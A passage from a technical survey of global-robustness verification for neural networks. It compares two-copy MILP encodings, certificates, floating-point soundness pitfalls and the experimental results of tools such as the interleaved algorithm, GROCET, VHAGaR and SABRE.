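| Δz − ½Δh₁ + ½Δh₂ ≤ 1/8 | 1 |
| Δh₁ − ½Δx₁ − ¼Δx₂ ≤ 3/40 | 1/2 |
| −Δh₂ − ¼Δx₁ + ½Δx₂ ≤ 3/40 | 1/2 |
| Δx₁ ≤ 1/10 | 3/8 |
| −Δx₂ ≤ 1/10 | 1/8 |

After multiplication and addition, only Δz remains on the left and the right side is 1/4, which anyone can check without a solver. But the first three rows come from hulls, and each hull is valid only if the range used to build it is valid. The range ±1/4 for Δv in the first row needs its own certificate, which depends on the ranges of the hidden neurons. A complete proof therefore has to start at the first layer and certify each range before using it.

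The two branchings that reduce the bound to 1/5 leave three subproblems, each with a short certificate that Δz ≤ 1/5. The known worst pair, (1/2, 1/2) and (3/5, 2/5), attains Δz = 1/5, so the maximum is exactly 1/5. This proof does not rely on rounded arithmetic.

In larger programs, a solver's rounded multipliers rarely make the variable terms cancel exactly. If all the variables have known bounds, one can move each leftover term to the right side at its worst value, which loosens the result slightly but keeps it valid. Gokavarapu also proves that a Farkas certificate for a program with d variables never needs more than d + 1 inequalities, however many constraints the program has. Each subproblem's certificate can therefore stay small, although the number of subproblems may still grow exponentially.

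Gokavarapu illustrates the checks by hand on fragments with one or two ReLUs in a single copy of a network. The algebra applies to any linear program, so a second copy only adds variables and constraints. It is unclear whether anyone has produced such certificates for a full two-copy search.

### The network that actually runs

Even a perfect certificate applies to a network that computes with real numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that the deployed network can behave differently, because computers round after each operation and may add numbers in a different order from run to run. For example, evaluating 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision, which cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1.

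They built such sums into a classifier of handwritten digits as hidden switches that flip its answers in some computing environments. Triggering a switch cut accuracy from 98.11% to 0.11%. They then ran eight verifiers of local robustness, in ten configurations, on the first 100 test images. All ten configurations missed the switch that depends on precision and the hardest of the three that depend on the order of addition. None of the environments they tried triggered this hardest switch, but they argue that a sound verifier should still have found it, because some order of addition triggers it.

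MIPVerify, Tjeng and colleagues' verifier, was one of the eight and found only the easiest switch. It also failed an older attack that exploits numerical errors in the solver. Szász and colleagues did not test VHAGaR, but it is a module in MIPVerify and uses the solver Gurobi, so its results depend on the same kind of computation.

They offer no verifier that avoids the problem. If a deployment always adds in the same known order, interval arithmetic that follows this order and the same rounding rules gives valid bounds. If the order can vary, the verifier must find the order that produces the most extreme result, which they suspect is NP-hard in general.

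In real arithmetic, two runs on the same input always agree, so every network satisfies global robustness at δ = 0. On hardware that changes the order of addition, however, the same input can produce two different outputs. The difference is usually tiny for an ordinary network, but a designer could hide a switch in the network that makes it as large as they want. A two-copy program cannot represent this difference, because both copies compute the same real-number function and so always agree on equal inputs.

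## How tight the interleaved bounds are in experiments

Wang and colleagues' algorithm relaxes most ReLUs and looks back only a few layers, so it returns an upper bound on ε. In 2022 they measured how far this bound lies above ε on eight trained networks. Five predict the fuel consumption of cars in the Auto MPG dataset. These networks have two fully connected hidden layers with 8 to 64 neurons in total, and the perturbation is δ = 0.001. The other three classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They have one to three convolutional layers and one fully connected hidden layer, and δ = 2/255.

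Gurobi solved all the programs on a machine with four 3.6 GHz Xeon cores and 16 GB of memory, using the settings described earlier (a window of 2 for the car networks and 3 for the digit networks).

### Networks small enough for an exact answer

On the car networks, Wang and colleagues also tried to compute ε exactly, both with the version of Reluplex built into the verifier Marabou and by solving the basic twin encoding as a MILP.

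| Hidden neurons | Reluplex | Exact MILP | Interleaved algorithm | Exact ε | Certified limit | Excess over ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 s | 0.1 s | 0.3 s | 0.0583 | 0.0657 | 13% |
| 12 | 130 s | 0.2 s | 0.4 s | 0.0527 | 0.0722 | 37% |
| 16 | 8 h | 0.8 s | 1 s | 0.0496 | 0.0653 | 32% |
| 32 | over 24 h | 74 s | 5 s | 0.0481 | 0.0673 | 40% |
| 64 | over 24 h | over 24 h | 50 s | unknown | 0.0731 | unknown |

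The caption of the printed table swaps the two exact methods, which makes Reluplex look faster. The paper's text and the short version that Wang and colleagues published in 2023 label them correctly.

The exact MILP is slightly faster than the interleaved algorithm up to 16 neurons. From 16 to 32 neurons, the MILP's time grows by a factor of about 90 and the interleaved algorithm's by a factor of 5. At 64 neurons, neither exact method finished within a day.

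These runs differ in both encoding and exactness, because the exact MILP uses the basic encoding and the interleaved runs are approximate. Wang and colleagues did not solve the interleaved encoding as an exact program, so the speedup could come entirely from the approximation. They also did not relax the basic encoding on any trained network, and they directly compared linked and unlinked relaxations only on the two-neuron example.

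The exact ε falls as the networks grow, while the certified limit stays between 0.065 and 0.073, so the largest of the four solved networks has the largest excess. Part of the excess comes from the relaxed neurons and part from the window. These networks have three layers, so a window of 2 at the output starts from the first hidden layer rather than the input. Wang and colleagues did not vary the two settings separately, so it is unknown how much of the 13% to 40% excess comes from each.

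### Why the ratio to an attack is not the error

The digit networks have no exact value to compare with, so Wang and colleagues attacked every image in the dataset with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the perturbed image to increase the output change and then moves it back within the allowed distance. The largest output change they found is a lower limit on ε.

The table shows results for the two outputs (of ten) that the paper lists for each network. The last column gives the bounds from GROCET, a later tool that uses backward substitution instead of the solver. Wang and colleagues tested GROCET on the same three networks.

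| Hidden neurons | Attack | Interleaved algorithm | GROCET |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,416 | 0.347 and 0.300 | 0.578 and 0.572 (4.8 h) | 0.446 and 0.398 (0.3 h) |
| 3,872 | 0.453 and 0.420 | 0.874 and 0.723 (3.3 h) | 0.718 and 0.666 (1.3 h) |
| 5,824 | 0.519 and 0.407 | 1.521 and 1.175 (3.5 h) | 1.412 and 1.106 (2.8 h) |

The text of the 2022 paper gives a range of 1,472 to 7,176 hidden neurons for these networks, which does not match its table. The GROCET paper repeats the table's counts, so those are probably correct.

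The interleaved limits are 1.7 to 2.9 times the attack's values. Part of this gap comes from the certified limit being too high and part from the attack's value being too low, and the ratio can't separate the two. The attack probably underestimates ε because its gradient steps can stop at a local maximum and start only from images in the dataset, while ε covers every input in the domain, including noise. If the attack found half of the true ε, a ratio of 2 would mean that the certified limit was exact. Because the attack's value can't exceed the true ε, every certified limit is less than three times the true ε.

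Given GROCET's results, the true ε for the first output of the smallest digit network is between 0.347 and 0.446, so the interleaved algorithm's bound of 0.578 is 30% to 67% too high. For the first output of the largest digit network, the algorithm's bound is between 8% and 193% too high.

### GROCET on larger networks

GROCET ran on an Nvidia Titan RTX graphics card, so its running times are not directly comparable with those of the interleaved algorithm. On the smallest digit network, GROCET was 16 times as fast as the interleaved algorithm, and its certified limits were 23% and 30% lower. On the largest, it saved less than an hour and lowered the limits by 6% to 7%. Wang and colleagues state in their 2023 summary that GROCET closed 9% to 60% of the gap between the certified limit and the attack, but the range calculated from the results listed for two outputs per network is 9% to 64%.

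The smallest digit network also shows that GROCET's advantage must come from splitting the problem on the sign of Δy at selected neurons. This network has three layers, so the older algorithm's window of 3 already reaches from the output to the input. That algorithm's programs contain the same hulls as GROCET's substitution step, along with constraints on y and some exact neurons. Substitution alone could therefore do no better than those programs, if the solver finished them. The user can also stop GROCET's splitting search at any time and keep the best bound so far.

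Wang and colleagues also tested two networks for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, with δ = 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this δ is about a quarter of one brightness level in an 8-bit image. In these runs, the interleaved algorithm did not encode any neurons exactly.

| Hidden neurons | Attack | Interleaved algorithm | GROCET |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,352 | 0.817 and 0.761 | 291 and 292 (5.7 h) | 261 and 261 (1 h) |
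| 10,816 | 1.136 and 1.074 | 1,287 and 1,241 (31 h) | 848 and 867 (28 h) |

These limits are sound but of little use. If a class score may move by 848, the class is guaranteed to stay the same only for inputs with a confidence of about 1,700 or more, far above what classifiers normally produce. The attack's value may be far too low here too, but if it is accurate, the limits are too large by a factor of about 3 for each of the six hidden layers. The same calculation gives at most 1.3 per layer for the largest digit network, so the looseness depends on the weights as well as the depth.

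GROCET's limit is a differentiable function of the weights, so training can reduce it. Wang and colleagues added a penalty on the width of the certified interval to the loss, with sign splitting switched off. The penalty depends only on the weights and δ, so computing it takes no more work when a training step uses more examples. On the larger CIFAR-10 network, the two limits fell from 848 to 55.8 and from 867 to 70.0. Test accuracy also fell, from 75.6% to 69.4%, while training accuracy rose from 71.0% to 87.8%. Wang and colleagues suspect overfitting, because the new penalty replaced the usual penalty on large weights.

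On the digit network with 3,872 neurons, the same training raised test accuracy from 95.8% to 96.9%. One limit rose slightly and the other fell by about a tenth. The paper reports no attack results for the retrained networks, so it is unclear whether they became less sensitive or only easier to bound.

### What the cruise-control proof needs

The cruise-control study from the opening section shows how tight the bounds may need to be for a real requirement. The simulated car is safe while its distance to the car ahead stays between 0.5 and 1.9 and its speed between 0.1 and 0.7, in the simulation's units. The speed of the car ahead varies between 0.2 and 0.6. The network has three convolutional and two fully connected layers, was trained on 100,000 images, and receives a new 24 × 48 pixel image every 100 milliseconds.

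The tolerance of 0.14 comes from a control invariant set, a set of safe states that the car never leaves as long as the disturbances stay within their limits. The network's ordinary error and the certified bound on the perturbation's effect add up to 0.1298, so the proof succeeds by a margin of 0.0102. It would have failed if the certified bound had been 20% higher, and the bounds for three of the four small car networks were loose by more than 20%.

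Bounding two unlinked copies layer by layer would have given a much looser limit, at least as wide as the network's whole range of outputs. If the domain contains images from the entire safe band, that range is at least 1.25 wide, about 22 times the certified 0.0568.

The safety claim depends on several assumptions besides the certified limit:

- The images lie in a box with a lower and an upper limit for each pixel, and the perturbation stays within its own limit.
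- The worst error in the dataset also holds for new images. An error above about 0.083 on one of them would already break the argument.
- The car knows its own speed exactly.
- A linear model describes the motion, with small model errors whose limits Wang and colleagues estimated from simulations.

The printed model also mistakenly adds the speed deviation of the car ahead directly to the distance. The distance could then grow by 0.2 in a single 100-millisecond step, and no controller could keep the car in the safe band. The coefficient should be −0.1, which is the step length in seconds with the sign that the paper's definitions require. This is presumably a misprint, since the simulated car behaved as the analysis predicted.

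In the simulations, Wang and colleagues disturbed the images with the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack that does not search for the worst case. At 5/255 the error sometimes exceeded 0.14, but the car never reached an unsafe state. Keeping the error within 0.14 is sufficient for safety, but a car that briefly exceeds it may still be safe.

### Why adding y to the hull helps little

Where ReLUs stay relaxed, the hull makes two simplifications: it leaves out y, and it treats each pair of corresponding neurons alone.

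The obvious remedy for the first, a relaxation that covers y, Δy and Δx together, gains nothing for much of a neuron's range. Take the earlier neuron with L = −2, U = 3 and Δy in [−0.1, 0.1], and two possible pairs of runs. In one, y rises from 2.5 to 2.6, so Δx = 0.1. In the other, y falls from −0.5 to −0.6, so Δx = 0. Every convex relaxation must contain both pairs and therefore their average, which has y = 1, Δy = 0 and Δx = 0.05, even though the true Δx at that point is zero.

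The same construction works for any y between −0.95 and 1.45, and a mirrored one gives Δx = −0.05. So over almost half of the neuron's range, even the best convex relaxation of this one neuron is as loose at Δy = 0 as the hull without y.

Methods without a MILP have the same difficulty. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) bounds the difference between two networks with zonotopes and treats each combination of activation states separately. The method still has to add an error term when a neuron is unstable in both networks, or active in one and unstable in the other.

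### What joint relaxations could add

Constraining neurons jointly can tighten the bounds further. In the two-neuron network with δ = 0.1, the relaxed program gives a bound of ±0.25 because it bounds Δh₁ and Δh₂ separately. Over all real pairs of runs, Δh₁ − Δh₂ stays between −0.2 and 0.2. Adding these two inequalities to the program keeps Δv within ±0.2, and the output neuron's hull then gives Δz ≤ (0.2 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2, which is the exact answer.

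Research on single runs gives some idea of how much computation joint inequalities require. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, add joint inequalities to Marabou for only two or three neurons, which a scoring rule picks from one layer. Two neurons need 4 inequalities, three need 20, and four would need 72. Their method sets the limit in each inequality by going through every combination of activation states and keeping the loosest result.

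The experiment covered 344 local robustness questions about digit classifiers, with a time limit of just under four hours per question. Marabou solved 202 of them with its usual single-neuron bounds and 301 with the selected joint inequalities. A version that generated joint inequalities for nearly all neurons solved only 94, because computing them took too long. On many easy questions, the selected inequalities took more time than they saved.

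Using two copies of the network raises the number of activation-state combinations to check from 4 to 16 for a pair of neurons and from 8 to 64 for a group of three, although close inputs rule many of them out. Shmuel and Katz tested only properties of a single run, so the benefit for global robustness is still a guess.

Joint inequalities also have a limit that more computing power does not remove. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) proves that a convex relaxation that handles one layer at a time is incomplete even if it treats all neurons of each layer jointly and optimally. For any error size, there is a network on which the relaxation is at least that far off. The result extends to relaxations that cover any fixed number of layers together.

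Their small example has two inputs in [−1, 1] and the hidden values

u₁ = relu(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5)
u₂ = relu(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5).

Later layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which ranges from 1 to 2. The hidden values (2, 0) and (0, 2) both occur, so a convex relaxation must also allow their midpoint (1, 1), where the output would be 0.

The example also works for two copies. With δ = 2, any two inputs form an allowed pair, and the exact ε is 1. A layer-by-layer relaxation must allow (1, 1) in one copy and (2, 0) in the other, so its bound on ε is at least 2, no matter how many neurons from both copies it combines.

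Mao and colleagues also show how to make such relaxations exact, either by rewriting the network with additional ReLU neurons that leave its function unchanged or by dividing the input domain into convex pieces. They show that joint relaxations need fewer pieces than single-neuron ones.

Dividing the problem also produces new linear constraints, which can narrow the ranges that the hulls use. Many verifiers compute these ranges once and keep them, because updating every layer after each split takes too long. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) updates them quickly on a graphics processor. One of its two methods uses the new constraints to shrink the box of allowed inputs, then re-evaluates each neuron's stored linear bounds on the smaller box. In single-run verification, the approach removed up to 96% of the subproblems on some benchmarks.

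The box of input differences could shrink in the same way. In the two-neuron network, on the branch where Δy₁ = Δx₁ + 0.5Δx₂ ≥ 0, Δx₁ must be at least −0.05 rather than −0.1, because Δx₂ is at most 0.1. The largest possible Δy₂ then falls from 0.15 to 0.125, so a split at the first hidden neuron also tightens the hull at the second.

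## How far exact search scales

Wang and colleagues' exact program for a network with 64 hidden neurons had not finished after a day. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's verifier VHAGaR handled a digit classifier with 2,077 neurons in about five minutes per pair of classes, with upper and lower bounds that agreed after rounding. Yet VHAGaR reached its three-hour limit on a network with 20 neurons. The number of neurons is therefore a poor predictor of running time.

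### What drives the cost

The search splits on activation states, and constraints between the copies reduce the number of joint states. With n unstable pairs of neurons, of which o are ordered and e are tied (always in the same state in both copies), the search has at most

2ᵉ · 3ᵒ · 4ⁿ⁻ᵉ⁻ᵒ

assignments to consider. For 30 pairs, ordering all of them reduces this from about 10¹⁸ to 2 × 10¹⁴, and tying all of them reduces it to 10⁹.

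A larger domain makes more neurons unstable. Fukuda and colleagues counted the unstable ReLUs among the 2,068 in two copies of a network, for inputs in a small box around one image. On average, about 17 were unstable when they perturbed an eighth of the input coordinates, 36 for a quarter, 83 for half and 406 for all of them. Their verifier solved 41 of 45 problems when an eighth of the coordinates were perturbed and 24 when all were. An exact program would need a binary variable for each unstable ReLU, though their verifier does not search exactly. VHAGaR's domain is far larger than a small box, because every pixel can range from 0 to 1.

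Experiments with a single copy of the network show the same sensitivity. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* describes attempts to save time by checking the neighbourhoods of several similar images together. Even the two most similar test images of handwritten digits differ by 0.33 in some pixel, far more than the usual width of a neighbourhood. Merging the neighbourhoods at the input layer made the analysis slow, and most of the proofs failed.

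Depth slows exact search because the ranges get looser from layer to layer, so more neurons count as unstable. According to the same work on mini-batches, the running time of complete verifiers grows with depth even for one copy of the network. None of VHAGaR's networks has more than three hidden layers, so its results don't show how it would perform on deeper ones.

The solver also needs a good feasible solution early, because it can then discard subproblems that it would otherwise have to split.

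### An attack without a fixed image

An ordinary adversarial attack searches for a perturbation that changes a given image's class. A global question has no given image, so the attack that supplies VHAGaR's cutoff and hints adjusts the image and the perturbation together. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen call this a hyper-adversarial attack.

To choose starting points for class c, the attack doubles the dataset with random images and sorts the images that the network places in c by confidence. It then picks its starting images at even steps through the list. For each starting image, it looks for a changed image x and an allowed perturbation, which turns x into x̂, that maximise

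conf(x, c) + ρ · min(conf(x̂, t), τ).

Here conf(x, c) is the network's confidence in class c for input x, t is the rival class and τ is a small positive number. The first term is larger for images that the network places firmly in c, and the second is larger for perturbations that move them into t. The second term stops growing once the network assigns x̂ to t with confidence τ, and after that the attack can increase the objective only through the first term.

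To balance the two terms, the attack sets the weight ρ to 1.01 times the size of the first term's gradient, divided by the size of the second's plus a small constant that prevents division by zero. Until the perturbed image reaches t, the second term's weighted gradient is therefore about 1% larger than the first term's gradient, regardless of their sizes before weighting.

A small example uses a network for 4×4 images and a perturbation that blackens the top-left pixel. The attack starts from six images with confidences from 1 to 6. All six converge to a confidence of 2, the exact optimum, and those that started closest to 2 converge first. The optimum isn't known in advance, so the starting images cover a wide range of confidences to make it likely that some start near it.

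The solver then receives 2 as a cutoff. No input that leaves all four first-layer neurons inactive in the first copy can reach this confidence, so the solver can discard these cases, which make up a sixteenth of all assignments of the binaries. The hints from the attack also match the optimal solution in this example.

The attack runs on GPUs while the CPUs compute the neurons' bounds and the dependencies between the copies. These preparations take less than two minutes in total, and solving the main program takes most of the remaining time.

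### The experiments

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested networks with 20 to 2,077 neurons on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They used all seven kinds of perturbation that VHAGaR supports, but not every kind on every network. Gurobi 10.0 solved the programs on a server with two AMD EPYC 7713 processors, 2 TB of memory and eight A100 graphics cards.

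Each run covered one class and one rival, with a time limit of three hours. Ten classes give 90 such pairs, so a single combination of network and perturbation could take up to 270 hours if the runs were sequential. The published figures are averages over the pairs, with each bound expressed as a percentage of the highest confidence that any input can reach in the class.

The table shows three of the perturbations. A single number means the rounded lower and upper bounds agree, and the mean time per pair is in brackets.

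| Network | L∞, up to 0.05 per pixel | Brightness, up to 0.1 | Black 5×5 square near the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 100 neurons | 57–58% (3.9 min) | 22% (9.2 min) | 60% (1.6 min) |
| Digits, 550 neurons | 23–44% (180 min) | 15–22% (180 min) | 20% (0.4 min) |
| Digits, 2,077 neurons | 25% (4.9 min) | 9–13% (88 min) | 18–19% (2.4 min) |
| Clothing, 550 neurons | 30–59% (178 min) | 17–52% (118 min) | 13% (4.2 min) |
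| Photographs, 664 neurons | not reported | not reported | 16–25% (46 min) |

In the L∞ column, the largest digit network took far less time to verify than the 550-neuron one. Both have two convolutional layers, but the filters move one pixel at a time in the larger network and three in the smaller, which may or may not explain the difference. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen report how many neurons each network has but not how many are unstable, which would be more useful. The 550-neuron networks for digits and clothing have the same architecture, yet their results differ widely, so the trained weights matter too.

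Training can also make a network easier to verify. The 100-neuron network in the table was trained on attacked images, a common defence. For brightness changes of up to 0.1, its mean verification time was 9.2 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for a network of the same shape trained without this defence.

Verification of the 20-neuron network reached the time limit under changes of contrast. The program multiplies each pixel by an unknown factor, and because both are variables, the constraint is quadratic. For factors between 1 and 1.5, the bounds stopped at 0.4% and 0.8% for this network and ended at 3% and 30% for the undefended 100-neuron network. These programs are outside the linear encodings described so far, even though the two copies of the network are the same.

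### How many searches closed

The published tables cover 98 different combinations of network and perturbation. In 40 of them, the rounded lower and upper bounds agree. In another 31 they differ by at most one percentage point, and in the remaining 27 by more. Ten combinations have a gap of ten points or more:

- three with L∞ perturbations, on the 550-neuron networks for digits and clothing
- three with brightness changes, all on the clothing network
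- two with contrast changes, on the undefended 100-neuron network
- two on the photograph network, one with a black square and one with a patch of freely changed pixels.

None of the ten combinations for photographs closed, even after rounding.

These counts can mislead in both directions. A row whose averages agree may still include pairs that did not finish. For example, one row for the 100-neuron network has 4% for both bounds but a mean time of 99 minutes, which suggests that some pairs ran for the full three hours.

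A gap can also remain when the solver stops before the time limit. When the perturbation rotates digits by one degree, the 550-neuron network has bounds of 71% and 74% after a mean of 1.4 minutes. None of the 90 pairs can have used all 180 minutes, because one alone would raise the mean to at least 2 minutes. The solver probably stopped early because the remaining relative gap was within its tolerance.

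The bound can also be too high to be useful even when the solver closes the gap. The most confident digits in the dataset reach about 42% of the 2,077-neuron network's highest possible confidence. With L∞ perturbations of up to 0.05, the bound is 25%, so some real images exceed it and are safe. At 0.1, the bound is about 50%, which on average is more than any image in the dataset reaches.

Sampling is quick but underestimates the bound. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also estimated the bound from 70,000 images in each dataset, and VHAGaR's lower bounds averaged 9.2 times those estimates. For blackening the top-left 5×5 square on the 550-neuron digit network, the estimate was 0%, probably because digit images are already black there. The true bound is 9%, which other inputs reach.

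### The comparison with Marabou

Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, decides whether a network is robust at one given confidence, so Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen ran it repeatedly in a binary search over confidence values. They report that VHAGaR had an average gap of 1.9, compared with 154.7 for Marabou, and was 130.6 times faster.

The unit of the first two figures is unclear. VHAGaR's gap averages 3.1 percentage points over the 50 rows of the paper's two main tables. Converting each row back to the network's own scores gives an average of about 1.8, so the published averages are probably in scores.

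Marabou's figure is large because its searches barely narrowed the gap between their upper and lower bounds. In every row, its average upper bound is above 100% of the highest possible confidence, and a bound that high proves nothing. Its lower bounds are more informative, and on the 100-neuron network some come close to VHAGaR's.

The factor of 130.6 depends on a few very fast runs. It is close to the average of the speed ratios in the main tables, about 133, but the median ratio is only about 37, and two rows for the 20-neuron network contribute more than a third of the sum of the ratios. However, Marabou's mean time equals the three-hour limit in 39 of the 48 rows where it ran, so the real ratios there may be higher.

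### What the dependencies and the attack contribute

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also ran two reduced versions of VHAGaR, one without the attack and one without the attack or the dependencies. The table gives mean minutes per pair on the digit networks.

| Network and perturbation | Plain program | With dependencies | With dependencies and attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 neurons, brightness up to 1 | 18.5 | 8.2 | 4.8 |
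| 100 neurons, brightness up to 0.1 | 34.6 | 18 | 9.2 |
| 550 neurons, brightness up to 1 | 91 | 53 | 44 |
| 550 neurons, black 3×3 square | 180 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 550 neurons, patch of up to 3×3 | 180 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 550 neurons, shift by three pixels each way | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The full version is 78.6 times faster than the plain program on average across the six cases, but only 2 to 5 times faster in four of them. In the other two, the speedups are 200 and about 257, which are lower limits because the plain program ran out of time.

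The two large speedups come almost entirely from the dependencies. Both are for small squares, which tie many of the pairs. For brightness changes, which order pairs instead of tying them, the dependencies roughly halve the time.

Adding the attack makes the search 1.7 times faster on average. Its effect on the first solution is much larger. For brightness changes on the 550-neuron network, where the true value is 44%, the full version had a lower bound of 36% after 0.7 minutes, while the plain program took 12 minutes to reach 23%. For the black square, the plain program took 40 minutes to find any useful solution.

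Finding a solution early saves less time overall because the solver must still prove that no better one exists. After three hours on the 3×3 patch, the plain program had the correct lower bound of 13%, but its upper bound was still 34%. For the black square, its bounds were 4% and 24%, and the true value was 9%. According to the paper's text, the plain program's upper bounds were 1.05 times above the full version's, but the table's six rows give an average of about 1.6.

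### Small perturbations take longest

One might expect a small perturbation to be easier to analyse, since the two runs stay closer together. On the 100-neuron network, the opposite happened:

| Largest change per pixel (L∞) | Bound | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 0.1 min |
| 0.1 | 80–81% | 0.4 min |
| 0.05 | 57–58% | 3.9 min |

The 550-neuron digit network took 1.2 minutes at 0.5, 166 minutes at 0.1 and the full three hours at 0.05. The pattern was the same for black squares on the 100-neuron network. A 9×9 square near the middle took 0.8 minutes, while the same square in the corner, where it has little effect on the class, took 99 minutes.

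The relaxation is probably part of the reason. Much of the basic twin encoding's slack does not shrink with the perturbation, as in the two-neuron network, so the solver must remove a larger share of the bound by branching. For L∞ perturbations, VHAGaR also has no ordering constraints to help the solver.

The cutoff probably matters too. If the attack finds a change of class at 98% of the highest confidence, the solver only has to consider inputs with confidence above that level, which few activation patterns produce, whereas a cutoff of 2% excludes almost no inputs.

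Adding the interleaved encoding's bounds on Δy to VHAGaR's program could help most with small L∞ perturbations, where those bounds are narrowest. Neither research group tested the combination.

### From 64 neurons to 2,077

The two figures come from very different tests. Wang and colleagues bounded the change in the output, while VHAGaR bounds the confidence. VHAGaR's smallest L∞ limit was 50 times the size of their perturbation, and its server had about 125 times as much memory.

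Some of VHAGaR's results show that these differences do more than its new techniques to get exact search past 64 neurons. Without dependencies or the attack, the program finished the brightness cases on the 100-neuron network in 18.5 and 34.6 minutes on average. The L∞ result on the 2,077-neuron network did not depend on ordering constraints either. The attack may have helped there, but the ablation does not include an L∞ case.

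Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen could not compare the two encodings directly, on the same networks and properties, because the code for the interleaved method was unavailable when they wrote. Later evaluations have other aims. Fukuda and colleagues compare their verifier with an approximate one and with variants of their own search. Their networks have up to 9,518 neurons, but they restrict the images to small boxes and do not solve the problem exactly.

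*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) mainly compares its tool, TwoSafe, with a verifier that reaches 15 ReLU neurons. TwoSafe is approximate and handles a network 500 ReLUs wide or one with six layers of 50, with up to 561 inputs. According to the paper, global verifiers handle at most tens of neurons. This does not fit VHAGaR's results from 2024, although the two tools define confidence differently. TwoSafe uses the probability that the network assigns to its chosen class, while VHAGaR uses that class's lead in raw scores.

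Researchers have also applied two-copy MILPs to other properties. The 2025 privacy verifier by Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen covers the whole input domain but relaxes some neurons, so it is not an exact search.

VHAGaR's 2,077-neuron digit classifier appears to be the largest network that an exact two-copy search has handled over a full input domain. Of the 22 perturbations tested on it, 11 ended with equal upper and lower bounds after rounding, and the bounds were never more than four percentage points apart.

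## Splitting on activation states or on the sign of the difference

The exact searches described so far use activation splits, which fix one binary, a or â, at 0 in one subproblem and at 1 in the other.

A program with difference variables also allows a sign split, which treats Δy ≤ 0 and Δy ≥ 0 at one neuron as separate cases. Each case leaves one exact triangle for Δx. The activation split and the sign split are both safe, because every real pair of runs satisfies at least one case of each.

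### What each split removes

For the earlier neuron with L = −2, U = 3 and Δy in [−0.1, 0.1], each copy's triangle is 1.2 tall at zero before any split, and the hull is a band of height 0.1 on the plot of Δx against Δy. The table shows what remains after one split. The last column assumes that the verifier recomputes the second copy's range.

| Subproblem | What the relaxation allows for Δx | Share of the hull's area | Height of the copies' triangles |
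|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | Δy ≤ Δx ≤ (Δy + 0.1)/2 | 50% | first copy exact, second 0.097 |
| a = 0 | 0 ≤ Δx ≤ (Δy + 0.1)/2 | 50% | first copy exact, second 0.095 |
| Δy ≥ 0 | 0 ≤ Δx ≤ Δy | 25% | 1.2 in both |
| Δy ≤ 0 | Δy ≤ Δx ≤ 0 | 25% | 1.2 in both |

The sign split cuts more from the hull than the activation split, but it doesn't simplify either copy's own ReLU. The activation split makes one copy's ReLU linear and nearly fixes the state of the other's, since y ≥ 0 implies ŷ ≥ −0.1 when the two runs are this close.

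The second effect depends on the size of the perturbation. If Δy could range over [−2, 2], then y ≥ 0 would only imply ŷ ≥ −2, which was already known, and the second copy's triangle would stay 1.2 tall. Activation splits therefore probably do better when the inputs are very close, and sign splits when they are further apart.

### Which search can finish

Once the search has fixed the activation state of every unstable neuron in both copies, no ReLU is left to relax. The subproblem is then a linear program in which every feasible point is a real pair of runs, so its optimum is exact. Since the number of such subproblems is finite, the search always ends with the right answer, apart from rounding. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) showed that many earlier verification methods for single runs are special cases of branch and bound.

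Fixing the state in only one copy is not enough, because the other copy's ReLUs stay relaxed.

Fixing the sign of every difference is not enough either. At the neuron above, let y = 2 and ŷ = 2.1. The neuron is active in both runs, so the true Δx is 0.1. With the sign fixed at Δy ≥ 0, the relaxation still allows any Δx from 0 to 0.1. For instance, x = x̂ = 2.2 lies inside both triangles. Splitting again at another value, such as Δy = 0.05, does not help at this point, because the bounds at Δy = 0.1 are still 0 ≤ Δx ≤ Δy.

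A small network shows how this can block a proof. Let the input t range over [−1, 1], with

F(t) = relu(t) − relu(−t).

This equals t, so inputs at most 0.1 apart give outputs at most 0.1 apart. The first neuron has Δy = Δt and the second has Δy = −Δt, so fixing the sign of Δt fixes both signs. When Δt ≥ 0, the relaxed program allows t = 0 and t̂ = 0.1, with the first neuron's output rising from 0 to 0.1 and the second's falling from 0.1 to 0. These values satisfy every triangle and sign constraint, but the network's output rises by 0.2.

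No sign remains to split on, so a search that splits only on signs can never prove that ε = 0.15 holds. Splitting on activation states proves it quickly, because once the states are fixed, each copy's output equals its input and the difference is at most 0.1.

### Earlier branching over several runs

Before anyone split on the sign of the difference, Suresh, Banerjee and Singh (2024) used branch and bound for a different property of several runs in *Relational Verification Leaps Forward with RABBit*. The property concerns universal adversarial perturbations, where the same change is added to every input in a fixed set to make the network misclassify them. Their tool, *RABBit*, branches on each run separately and then combines the results in a MILP.

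Fukuda and colleagues argue that this wastes effort when the property is about the difference between two runs. Their verifier for global robustness, SABRE, splits only on the signs of differences. They state that it is incomplete and justify the choice by saying that a reasonably hard problem usually has more signs to split on than the time limit allows.

### How SABRE works

For each subproblem, SABRE takes the linear program described earlier, with both copies relaxed and linked by the hull, and adds the sign constraints collected so far. Each sign constraint is one linear inequality, and the program has no binary variables. SABRE then minimises and maximises the output difference.

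If both results are within ε, the subproblem is finished. Otherwise SABRE runs the real network on the pair of inputs that the linear program returned. If the pair violates the property, the search ends with that pair as a counterexample. If not, SABRE picks a hidden neuron whose sign is still undecided and adds two new subproblems to the queue. The property holds if the queue becomes empty.

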